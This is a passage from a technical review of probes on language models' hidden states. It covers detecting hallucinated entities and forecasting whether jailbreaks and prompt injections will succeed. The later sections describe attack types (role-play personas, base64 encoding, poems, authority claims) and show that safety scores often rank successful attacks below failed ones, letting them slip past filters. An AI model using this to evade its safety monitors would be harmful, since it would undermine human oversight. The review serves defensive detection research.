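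Suppose "born in 2002" is a hallucination and its four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token part adds 6.3 to the loss, nearly all of it from the three low scores. The entity part adds only 0.1, because one high score is enough to keep it small. If the entity were supported, the same 0.9 would add 2.3 to the entity part, so a supported entity needs low scores on every token. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the weight from the token part to the entity part. The token part gives the probe many examples to start from, and the entity part later lets it concentrate on the most informative token.

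In testing, an entity's score is likewise the maximum over its tokens. The AUROC on long answers covers only the entities that Claude labelled, so false alarms on the words in between do not lower it. In live use, those false alarms could interrupt an answer just as easily as false alarms on entities.

Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA probes, which add small trainable matrices to the layers below the probe. This turns part of the language model into a detector, so its score no longer measures how much information the original hidden states contained. Without any safeguard, the training also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.9 to 63.4 per cent. Adding a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities kept accuracy at 71.2 per cent and hardly changed the detector's AUROC on long answers (0.890 against 0.894).

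### Results against measures of uncertainty

For comparison, the researchers used three measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible tokens. To compute semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten continuations, grouped them by meaning and measured the spread over the groups. The table gives AUROCs, and each row includes the best of these three measures.

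| Test set | Model | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
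| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Both probes had a clear lead on long answers, including the medical ones, which were not in the training data. Semantic entropy may be at a disadvantage on long answers because the researchers cut the text just before an entity and sampled continuations, and a sentence can often continue in several true ways. On TriviaQA and MATH, the smaller model's linear probe fell slightly behind the best uncertainty measure. The TriviaQA figures are high partly because the test keeps only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removes the borderline cases.

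The MATH result is more surprising because the probes were trained only on entities. Solutions to these problems contain no labelled entities, so the score is the maximum over every token in the solution. This maximum tends to rise with length, and a model may write longer solutions to problems that are hard for it. The entropy baseline takes the same maximum and reached 0.782 and 0.689 on the two models, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result.

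With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of supported entities on LongFact, the linear probes caught 59 to 65 per cent of hallucinated entities and the LoRA probes caught 68 to 72 per cent. Obeso and colleagues also used such a detector to stop Llama-3.3-70B mid-answer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token scored above 0.5, the system replaced the answer with a statement that it did not know. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the share it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too large for practical use.

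### Reading the text with a second model

These probes may not be detecting a model's own knowledge that it is making something up, because they work almost as well on text the model did not write. Obeso and colleagues ran each of their five models, fitted with its LoRA probe, on answers written by the others. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own answers, and probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text. The main Llama probes were also trained on labelled answers from all five models.

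A model that rereads its own answer after the same prompt computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Any signal in those states that would be missing from another model reading the same text must therefore come from the first model's weights, which reflect what it has or hasn't learned.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses only an observer, a model that reads the source, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. The method averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear probe to estimate the probability that the answer contains any unsupported passage. The paper's main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers that six models wrote from supplied sources, and human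 annotators marked the unsupported passages.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers and tested on 2,700. AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with the 7B version, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Leaving one writer's answers out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. The researchers also asked the same four observers directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The probability of "Yes" gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, but the researchers tried just one prompt.

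Part of the probe's score comes from differences between writers. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3 per cent of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8 per cent, so recognising the writer's style helps to rank answers. Within each writer's answers, the AUROC of the 14B observer averaged 0.857. Answer length matters less. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

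The same study shows how much detection improves once the text is available. In a smaller test on 5,000 answers, detection from the observers' hidden states had an AUROC of about 0.52 just before the answer, 0.632 to 0.703 at the answer's second-last token, and 0.733 to 0.803 when the states were averaged over the whole answer. The gap might be smaller for the model that wrote the answers, because there is no particular reason for an observer's hidden states to predict another model's mistakes from the question.

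In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had earlier probed the internal states of observer models at the full stop that ends a text. Using Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, they distinguished supported from unsupported sentences in news summaries with an F1 of 0.99 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 for BBC articles. But a GPT-4.1 model had written both kinds of sentence, following instructions either to keep to the article or to add a made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up traces of those instructions. The probe also transferred well between the two news collections, but this does not rule out that possibility, because both collections used the same instructions.

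Their third dataset contains short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. On these stories, the probe's F1 was 0.75 with the 9B observer and 0.84 with the 27B observer. If half the endings are contradictory, as the paired design implies, flagging every story would score 0.67.

Some studies use a model as a reader of text it did not write, without describing it that way. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmarks supplied both the true and the false answers, so the models had written neither. Each test set held about 80 items, and Aiersilan chose the best layer by its score on those same items. On HaluEval, the spread of attention in the first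 layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. A difference that appears so early may reflect the wording or length of the answers more than a check against the source.

### What a reader's success implies

If a reader detects errors as well as the writer does, the signal need not depend on the writer knowing that it made a mistake. The reader may know the fact, notice that the source lacks it, or recognise the kind of detail that models often invent. Sometimes the text alone is enough to predict errors. In one task used by Li and colleagues, the answers had to give cybersecurity catalogue numbers, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. A predictor given only the numbers Qwen2.5-7B had written had an AUROC of 0.983, so using the model's hidden states could improve the prediction by almost nothing.

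A model's internal states may still hold information about its own correctness that another model's states lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions without answers, then trained probes on each model's states to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly. Over the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage in predicting its success. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so a sign that one will succeed is usually a sign that the other will too. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, each model's own states predicted its success better, by about 5 per cent, but they had no such advantage in mathematics.

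The size of that advantage is hard to interpret because the questions were chosen for the models' disagreement, so anything in the other model's states that tracks that model's own success gives the wrong prediction. Still, the advantage would not arise if both models' states reflected only the difficulty of the question. The result is consistent with the advantage hidden states had in forecasts made before the answer on factual recall, and suggests that a model's states contain a small signal specific to that model as well as a larger one that both models share.

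### Where the writer's own states did poorly

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, reported a much more negative result, also on RAGTruth. The task was to label each word as supported or unsupported, and only 5.6 per cent were unsupported. Itkin's own detector uses 33 features computed outside the model that generated the text. Twenty come from the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from a model that classifies whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence, and six come from the probabilities that TinyLlama, a separate small model, assigns to the words.

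A recurrent network then processes these features in both directions, so each word's score also depends on its neighbours. This helps because unsupported words come in runs. A word is unsupported 90 per cent of the time when the previous word is unsupported, and 0.6 per cent of the time when the previous word is supported. AUROC on the full test set was 0.840 with the network and 0.730 with a linear classifier that scored each word alone.

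Itkin compared this detector with probes on the writers' own hidden states, taken from four evenly spaced layers:

| Input and classifier | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's hidden states, linear probe | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Writer's hidden states, recurrent network | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| 33 outside features, recurrent network | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Both inputs, recurrent network | 0.748 | 0.793 |

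Itkin concludes that the writer does not "know" it is hallucinating. Yet the probes of Obeso and colleagues also read a writer's states token by token and reached about 0.86. The three designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Entity probes | Grounding Probe | Word-level probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from | the writer (Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3 70B) | a reader (3B to 14B) | the writer (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B) |
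| Error | false about the world | not supported by the source | not supported by the source |
| Labels from | Claude with web search | human annotators | human annotators |
| Unit scored | each entity, by its highest token | the whole answer | every word |
| Layers | one, near the end | one, near the middle | four, evenly spaced |
| Training answers | about 25,000 | 15,090 | about 2,500 available per writer |
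| Linear AUROC | 0.854 to 0.867 | 0.879 to 0.894 | 0.543 to 0.574 |

The choice of layers is an unlikely explanation. Itkin also tested all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B on 450 answers, and the best single layer reached only 0.527 with a linear probe and 0.590 with a recurrent network.

Whether the probe is scored on every word or on whole entities probably matters more. If annotators marked a ten-word passage as unsupported, the probe has to rank all ten words, including "the" and "of", above the supported words, whereas an entity probe needs only one high score at the right token. Rathmayr and colleagues also found that single tokens gave a much weaker signal than the average over an answer, even in a model that only reads the answer.

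Internal signals can still work with word-level labels. Itkin also tried attention features, which measure how much each word draws on the source compared with the answer so far. With Qwen3-14B as the reader, these features gave an AUROC of 0.726 with a linear classifier and 0.838 with the recurrent network on answers from the four open models. There were 160 such features, compared with 16,384 numbers per word from the hidden states of four layers.

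A large part of the problem could therefore be that the detectors have too many inputs for the available training data. Adding hidden states to the outside features made Itkin's detector worse, which suggests that the network fitted noise in the hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 14B observer. With all 5,120 inputs and the default settings, the probe ranked its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the input raised the test score to 0.894, and stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, worked about as well.

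Itkin's results show that a word-level signal is hard to extract from these two older models with these methods. They don't establish that the signal is absent, or that a reader's hidden states would have worked better. Neither Itkin nor Rathmayr and colleagues ran a direct test, which would probe writer and reader on the same answers with the same labels, pooling and regularisation.

### Transfer beyond the annotated text

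How well all these detectors work depends on the kind of text that annotators labelled. Obeso and colleagues found that, on trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers when tested on long answers, however many examples they had. This is inconvenient because trivia answers are much easier to label.

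The Grounding Probes transferred unevenly from RAGTruth to HaluEval. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries. Performance at a fixed threshold varied between writers even within RAGTruth. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe on the 14B observer had an F1 of 0.763 across all writers but about 0.40 on each of the two writers that hallucinated in roughly one answer in ten.

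A better classifier cannot remove errors in the labels. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, using the labels released by Obeso and colleagues. They report an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, however, the network caught only slightly more hallucinations than the linear probe, 70.2 per cent compared with 68.9 per cent. Their table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, so one column is probably wrong.

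When Obeso and colleagues replaced their annotator, Claude Sonnet 4, with the stronger Claude Opus 4, their AUROCs changed by only about 0.01. The two annotators come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be. Some errors are also hard to label by entity. If an answer gives the wrong year for a scientist's election to the National Academy of Sciences, the person, the academy and the year are all real, and only the connection between them is false. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues say their method cannot reliably identify these relational errors.

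## Forecasting whether a jailbreak will succeed

Researchers can forecast whether a jailbreak will succeed in much the same way as they forecast a wrong answer. They send a model harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts, have a judge label each reply, and train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict the label. Since every prompt in such a dataset can be harmful, the probe has to separate the attacks that produced a harmful answer from those that did not, rather than just recognise an attack.

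Whether a jailbreak is labelled a success depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that used languages with little training text succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7 per cent according to a Qwen3 model that followed a published scoring guide. The label also depends on the number of attempts. In a separate experiment, they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request. Keyword matching counted every request as a success, and the Qwen3 judge counted half. A probe trained on one reply per prompt therefore learns to predict one judge's verdict on a single reply.

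### Thirty-five attacks on five models

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Including the original requests, this gave 10,800 prompts, which they tested on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The methods included role-play personas, instructions to begin the reply in a set way, encodings such as base64, imitation encyclopaedia articles and runs of invented dialogue.

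The HarmBench grader, a language model, labelled the replies. It counted a reply as a success if the reply fulfilled the harmful request, even with warnings attached, but not if the reply was vague or incoherent. As a check, Kirch and colleagues compared HarmBench's success rates with those from a second grader, StrongREJECT, across models and datasets. The Spearman correlation was 0.82, but correlated rates do not guarantee that the graders gave individual replies the same labels.

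The main probes read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. One was linear, one was a multilayer perceptron (a neural network, here with one hidden layer of eight units), and one was a small transformer. Most attacks failed, so the researchers balanced the data to include equal numbers of successes and failures. They then randomly assigned 80 per cent of it to training and 20 per cent to testing. Accuracy was above 80 per cent on three models and at least 70 per cent on the other two. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of probe.

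| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Success rate of the best attack | Accuracy on known attacks | Mean accuracy on a held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 14% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 35% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 40% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | over 60% | 79–81% | 41–51% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | over 90% | 87–89% | 74–79% |

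The accuracies on known attacks would look less impressive if the data had not been balanced between successes and failures. The linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 90 per cent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the failed ones. Overall, about 8 per cent of attacks on that model succeeded. In 1,000 attempts at that rate, the probe would flag about 72 of the 80 successes and 153 of the 920 failures, so only about one warning in three would be correct. These false alarms matter less than false alarms about hallucinations, because the prompts they block are harmful anyway.

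### Holding out a whole attack type

In a random split, prompts from every attack appear in both the training and the test data. A wrapper often uses the same text each time, so a test prompt may share most of its words with training prompts. Each of the 300 requests also appears in 36 versions. A high score therefore shows that the probe can handle new combinations of familiar wrappers and requests, but not how well it would handle a new wrapper.

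Kirch and colleagues trained ten probes, each without examples of one of the ten most successful attacks, and tested each probe on the attack left out of its training data. Mean accuracy was typically under 70 per cent, and accuracy on individual attacks was often below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, with means of 74 to 79 per cent. The chart of these results has eleven rows, but the text describes ten held-out attacks, so the means may include one further case.

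Random guessing may be the wrong baseline here. Each held-out attack supplied 300 prompts, matching the number of harmful requests, which suggests the researchers did not balance these test sets. No attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded more than 14 per cent of the time. If the test sets were unbalanced, always predicting failure would have been right at least 86 per cent of the time, well above the probes' 55 to 64 per cent.

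A probe can also have low accuracy and still rank prompts well. If it scored all 300 prompts above its threshold for predicting success, and 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded, its accuracy would be 14 per cent however well it ranked them. We therefore can't tell from the accuracies that Kirch and colleagues report whether the probes had lost the ability to rank prompts or only had a misplaced threshold. A misplaced threshold may also partly explain the better result on Ministral, since a probe that predicts success too readily makes fewer mistakes on a model against which attacks often succeed.

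### Two explanations for the poor transfer

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different internal features, many of them non-linear, rather than through one shared mechanism. They acknowledge that there may be shared features their probes could not detect. When they used the multilayer perceptron to guide changes to hidden states, average compliance with 100 unwrapped harmful requests rose from 21 to 41 per cent or fell to about 5 per cent, depending on the direction of the change. This is evidence that the features the perceptron had found affect compliance. The probes' predictions give little support to the claim about non-linearity, because on held-out attacks the linear probe had a higher mean accuracy than the multilayer perceptron on three of the five models.

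A simpler explanation is that a probe learns to recognise attack types and how often each succeeds. In the dataset, requests encoded in base64 or ROT13 (a simple letter substitution) were among the least successful on all five models, so a probe could predict their outcomes well just by recognising encoded text.

Suppose that half of the prompts use attack A, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and half use attack B, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A probe that detects only the attack's wrapper, and predicts success for A and failure for B, is right 85 per cent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.85. But it cannot distinguish the A prompts that will succeed from those that will fail, and its prediction for a new attack C depends only on which known wrapper C resembles.

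Both explanations predict good results on known attacks and poor results on new ones, so the held-out test cannot decide between them. A more informative experiment would use equal numbers of successes and failures within each attack type, so that the type no longer predicts the outcome. It would also keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split. Researchers would then train a probe on some attack types and measure AUROC separately within each type:

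| Within familiar attack types | Within new attack types | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | the earlier success came from recognising the attack type |
| high | near 0.5 | different attacks work through different features |
| high | high | attacks share features that predict success |

This design needs many successes for each attack, but attacks rarely succeed that often against well-defended models. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the most successful attack worked on only about 42 of the 300 requests.

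### Prediction within one kind of attack

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, carried out part of such an experiment with Qwen3-14B. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn 1,197 harmful prose prompts into poems, which gave 2,397 prompts in all. Qwen3-14B produced unsafe answers to 10.4 per cent of the prose prompts and 46.9 per cent of the poems.

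Their predictor needed the first 50 output tokens, because its 72 features summarise how those tokens drew on different parts of the prompt. It distinguished poetry from prose with 98.5 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained separate classifiers for prose and poetry to predict whether the answer would be unsafe, keeping each poem in the same fold as its prose original. Accuracy was 67 per cent for prose and 66 per cent for poetry, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.72. Non-linear classifiers did no better.

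A weak signal therefore remains when the attack type is constant. A predictor given only whether a prompt was a poem would rank the combined set with an AUROC of 0.72, as high as the classifiers achieved within either format. On mixed data, it would be easy to mistake detecting the format for predicting the outcome. However, the 72 features are averages over many layers and tokens, so the model's hidden states may contain more information about the outcome.

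Two other results suggest that they do. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used the same attack on 70 harmful prompts and reports that a probe distinguished compliance from refusal with an AUROC of 0.85, though the sample is small. In a control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Luo and colleagues trained a predictor on outcomes, and it had an AUROC of 0.875 on held-out wrapper families. On familiar families, its AUROC was 0.156 higher than that of a baseline given each family's success rate, but the evidence for an advantage within families depended on which judge supplied the labels.

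A stricter comparison samples several replies to the same prompt, some of which comply and some of which refuse. The hidden states before generation are the same for all the replies, so *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) probes the hidden states at the first, third, fifth and tenth output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the probes predicted well whether the reply would comply. Neither the attack type nor the request can explain that result, but the opening words of the reply might, since a refusal often starts differently from an answer.

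### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which could give them time to reconsider a harmful request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether the final decision can be predicted before that working begins. They used Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful prompts were 2,000 adversarial ones from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. They also used 6,750 harmless prompts, many of which look harmful.

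Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal, and at least three had to agree. The label therefore measures compliance, which differs slightly from success because a model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. A linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reasoning predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. When the researchers ranked harmful and harmless prompts together, AUROC rose to 0.90–0.97, as expected, because recognising a harmless request then helps to predict the answer. Probes trained at earlier positions showed that the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

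For comparison, Ri and colleagues trained a text-only predictor on the first reasoning token. It scored close to chance on three models and 0.60 on GPT-OSS-20B. This makes it unlikely that the probe relied only on the word the model had just written, but it does not test how well the wording of the prompt would predict the outcome. They also split the prompts at random, without holding out an attack type, so some of the probe's success could come from recognising kinds of prompt that a given model usually refuses or answers.

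To test how much the reasoning changed the outcome, they sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt, cut each one off after 20 per cent of its length, and generated eight answers from that point. Answers that shared a partial trace nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. This shows that the decision is usually settled early in the reasoning, but it leaves open whether the decision is settled before the reasoning starts. A separate comparison tested that more directly by turning reasoning off, which left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set.

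*What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a smaller study of medical requests, places the decision later. While the model was still reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an intention to refuse appeared mostly after it had begun to answer. The same concerns appeared for requests the model gave in to, but no sign of refusal followed. The study translated internal states into words instead of training a probe on the outcome, so it may have missed an earlier signal of the kind Ri and colleagues found. Its sample is also too small to establish when the decision occurs.

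### A parallel in prompt injection

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model processes, such as a web page or a customer review. The attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instructions instead of the developer's. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe to detect injections and another, on attacked prompts only, to predict whether an injection will succeed. They used six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They determined whether each attack had worked using fixed rules for each task, which avoids some of the uncertainty of using a model as judge.

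Both probes use attention at the last prompt token. For each attention head, one of several attention units in a layer, they compute

ρ = I / (I + D)

where I is the attention on the developer's instructions and D is the attention on the outside material. If I is 0.3 and D is 0.1, ρ is 0.75. The two probes gave weight to largely different heads, and their weight vectors were nearly at right angles. For Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection took about 10 heads, whereas predicting its success typically took 100 to 300.

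The second probe made the defence much more selective. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of a text, with only weak protective instructions. Of 500 injections, 322 failed. The presence probe alone rejected all 322, although the model would still have completed its task. When both probes had to flag a prompt before the system rejected it, the system rejected about 40 of the 322 failed injections and let through about 8 of the 178 successful ones.

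The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 whichever of six attack types it was trained on and whichever it was tested on. That test did not include the success probe, which, as with jailbreaks, may partly have learned which kinds of injection tend to work.

### Checking the answer instead

Detection may transfer more easily once harmful text has begun to appear. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paused the model at random points in its reply and measured the probability that a disclaimer calling the text "illegal and unethical" would come next. They stopped the reply if the probability was high. This check uses output probabilities instead of hidden states. To make it more sensitive, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on replies labelled harmful or harmless.

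Across seven jailbreak methods, the average defence success rate rose from 31.0 to 95.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3 to 98.2 per cent on Mistral-7B. The training labels recorded the harmfulness of the reply rather than the success of a particular attack. This may help explain the consistent results, because different jailbreak prompts for the same request can lead to similar harmful answers. However, the check can stop a harmful answer only after the model has started writing it.

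## Recognising a harmful request versus predicting a successful attack

Most internal safety scores are trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Labels for this task are easy to obtain because they describe the prompt, so nobody has to generate and judge an answer. Luo and colleagues used matched prompts and real answers to test whether such scores also identify the jailbreaks most likely to work. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the jailbreaks that worked tended to have lower scores than those that failed. An operator who blocks high-scoring prompts may therefore be wrong to assume that the score picks out the most effective jailbreaks.

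### Intent, wrapper and outcome

The test keeps three yes-or-no variables apart:

- H, harmful intent, is 1 if the underlying request asks for something harmful.
- W is 1 if a jailbreak wrapper surrounds the request.
- Y, realised success, is 1 if a named model, generating text in a specified way, gives an answer that a named judge labels harmful.

A wrapped harmful request that the model refuses has H = 1, W = 1 and Y = 0. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without a wrapper, in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe trained on H scored this prompt 0.998, and a probe trained on Y scored it 0.069. Both scores are correct, because the request was harmful but the model's answer was not.

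The same score can have two different AUROCs. Its intent AUROC measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while its outcome AUROC measures how well it ranks successful attacks above failed ones among harmful prompts only.

To measure both, Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from the public JailbreakBench collection. They sent each goal to the model once as a plain request and once in a wrapper, for a total of 400 prompts. The five wrappers were a fictional role-play, a claim of special authority, a simulated assistant without filters, a ready-made opening that agrees to help, and a research pretext. Each wrapper was used for 20 harmful and 20 harmless goals, so a score that only detected wrappers could not distinguish harmful from harmless intent. The model always chose the most probable next token and wrote up to 256 tokens. Llama Guard 3, a safety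 classifier from Meta, then labelled the answers.

### Reading from a fixed position

A jailbreak wrapper changes the text of a prompt and can also change where a detector takes its reading. In *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), a probe on the last prompt token of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on plain prompts, flagged 95.0 per cent of harmful requests without a wrapper and 72.2 per cent of the same requests inside wrappers. Doda could locate the original request in 87 of the missed prompts, and the same probe flagged all 87 requests when applied to their own tokens. Taking the highest score over all tokens did not solve the problem, because it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

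Luo and colleagues avoided moving the measurement by inserting three learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's message. For each attention head, they added up the attention that the last input position gave to these vectors:

z = A₁ + A₂ + A₃

If a head's attention weights on the three vectors are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, z is their sum, 0.08. A set of decision trees combined the z values from 20 heads into one score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the vectors and the trees on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with harmfulness labels, then kept both fixed. The model generated its answers without the inserted vectors, so the measurement could not affect the outcomes.

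### Successful attacks score lower

The table gives the results for the 100 harmful goals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The intent AUROCs also use the 100 harmless goals.

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5 | 27 |
| Intent AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the requests more dangerous and harder to identify as harmful from the score. The reported average effects imply that it lowered the mean score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.65 to 0.39.

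The 27 successes and 73 failures among the wrapped harmful prompts make 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful attack had the higher score in only about 434 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the outcome AUROC is 0.109 to 0.343, which is clearly below chance. Sampling five further answers to each prompt gave AUROCs of 0.202 to 0.252, depending on what counted as a success.

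A score can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and still rank successful attacks below refused ones. Suppose a refused attack scores 0.9, a successful attack 0.6 and a harmless question 0.2. Both attacks score above the harmless question, so the AUROC for intent is 1, but the AUROC for outcome between the two attacks is 0. Inverting the score would not produce a useful filter, because the harmless question would then rank as the most dangerous prompt. The inverted score is informative only after another method has identified the prompts as harmful.

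Differences between wrappers account for part of the reversal. If the most effective wrappers also lower the score most, successful attacks will score lower overall even if the score is unrelated to success within each wrapper. When Luo and colleagues removed the average differences between wrappers, outcome AUROC moved closer to chance, to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444). Successful attacks had a lower mean score than failed ones within all five wrappers, although three wrappers produced only two successes each.

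The inserted vectors do not explain the below-chance result either. Four other internal signals had outcome AUROCs of 0.145 to 0.248 on the same prompts. One measures attention at the same boundary with nothing inserted, and another compares each layer's scores for refusal words and agreement words. A longer prompt also leaves less attention for any fixed position, and wrapping reduced attention to the whole region before the user's message from 0.383 to 0.225. After correcting for this and retraining the classifier, the outcome AUROC was 0.351, closer to chance but still below it.

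Llama Guard behaved differently when it judged the prompts instead of the answers. Its intent AUROC on wrapped prompts was 0.840, but its outcome AUROC was 0.507, so its scores barely separated successful attacks from failed ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for prompt-injection detectors, which missed successful and failed attacks at equal rates. A detector of harmful prompts therefore need not rank successful attacks below failed ones. On prompts from WildJailbreak, Llama Guard ranked successful attacks somewhat higher, with an outcome AUROC of 0.625.

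### What the reversal does to a filter

To see what this means in practice, Luo and colleagues turned the score into a filter. They set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of harmless BeaverTails prompts would exceed it, and on other harmless prompts from that dataset it flagged 5.7 per cent. A second threshold aimed at 10 per cent flagged 11.1 per cent. Applied to the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, the filter gave these results:

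| | No filter | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks blocked | 0 of 73 | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) |
| Successful attacks blocked | 0 of 27 | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |
| Successful attacks let through | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Successes among prompts let through | 27.0% | 35.4% | 57.6% |

At the 5 per cent threshold, 31 of the 35 blocked prompts were attacks that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly anyway. The filter still cuts the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would at the same false-alarm rate on harmless prompts.

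The last row of the table looks alarming partly because every prompt in this test is harmful. Real traffic is mostly harmless, and harmless prompts lower the share of successful attacks among the prompts that get through. When one wrapped harmless prompt was added for each harmful one, the filter at the 5 per cent threshold raised that share by 0.7 percentage points over random blocking, instead of 8.4.

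The researchers attribute only 24 per cent of the 23 misses at this threshold, or about five attacks, to the reversed ranking. They attribute 53 per cent to prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and 23 per cent to the general drop in scores after wrapping. At the 10 per cent threshold, the reversed ranking accounts for 53 per cent of the misses, because a more sensitive filter has fewer ordinary misses.

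### Training the same features on outcomes

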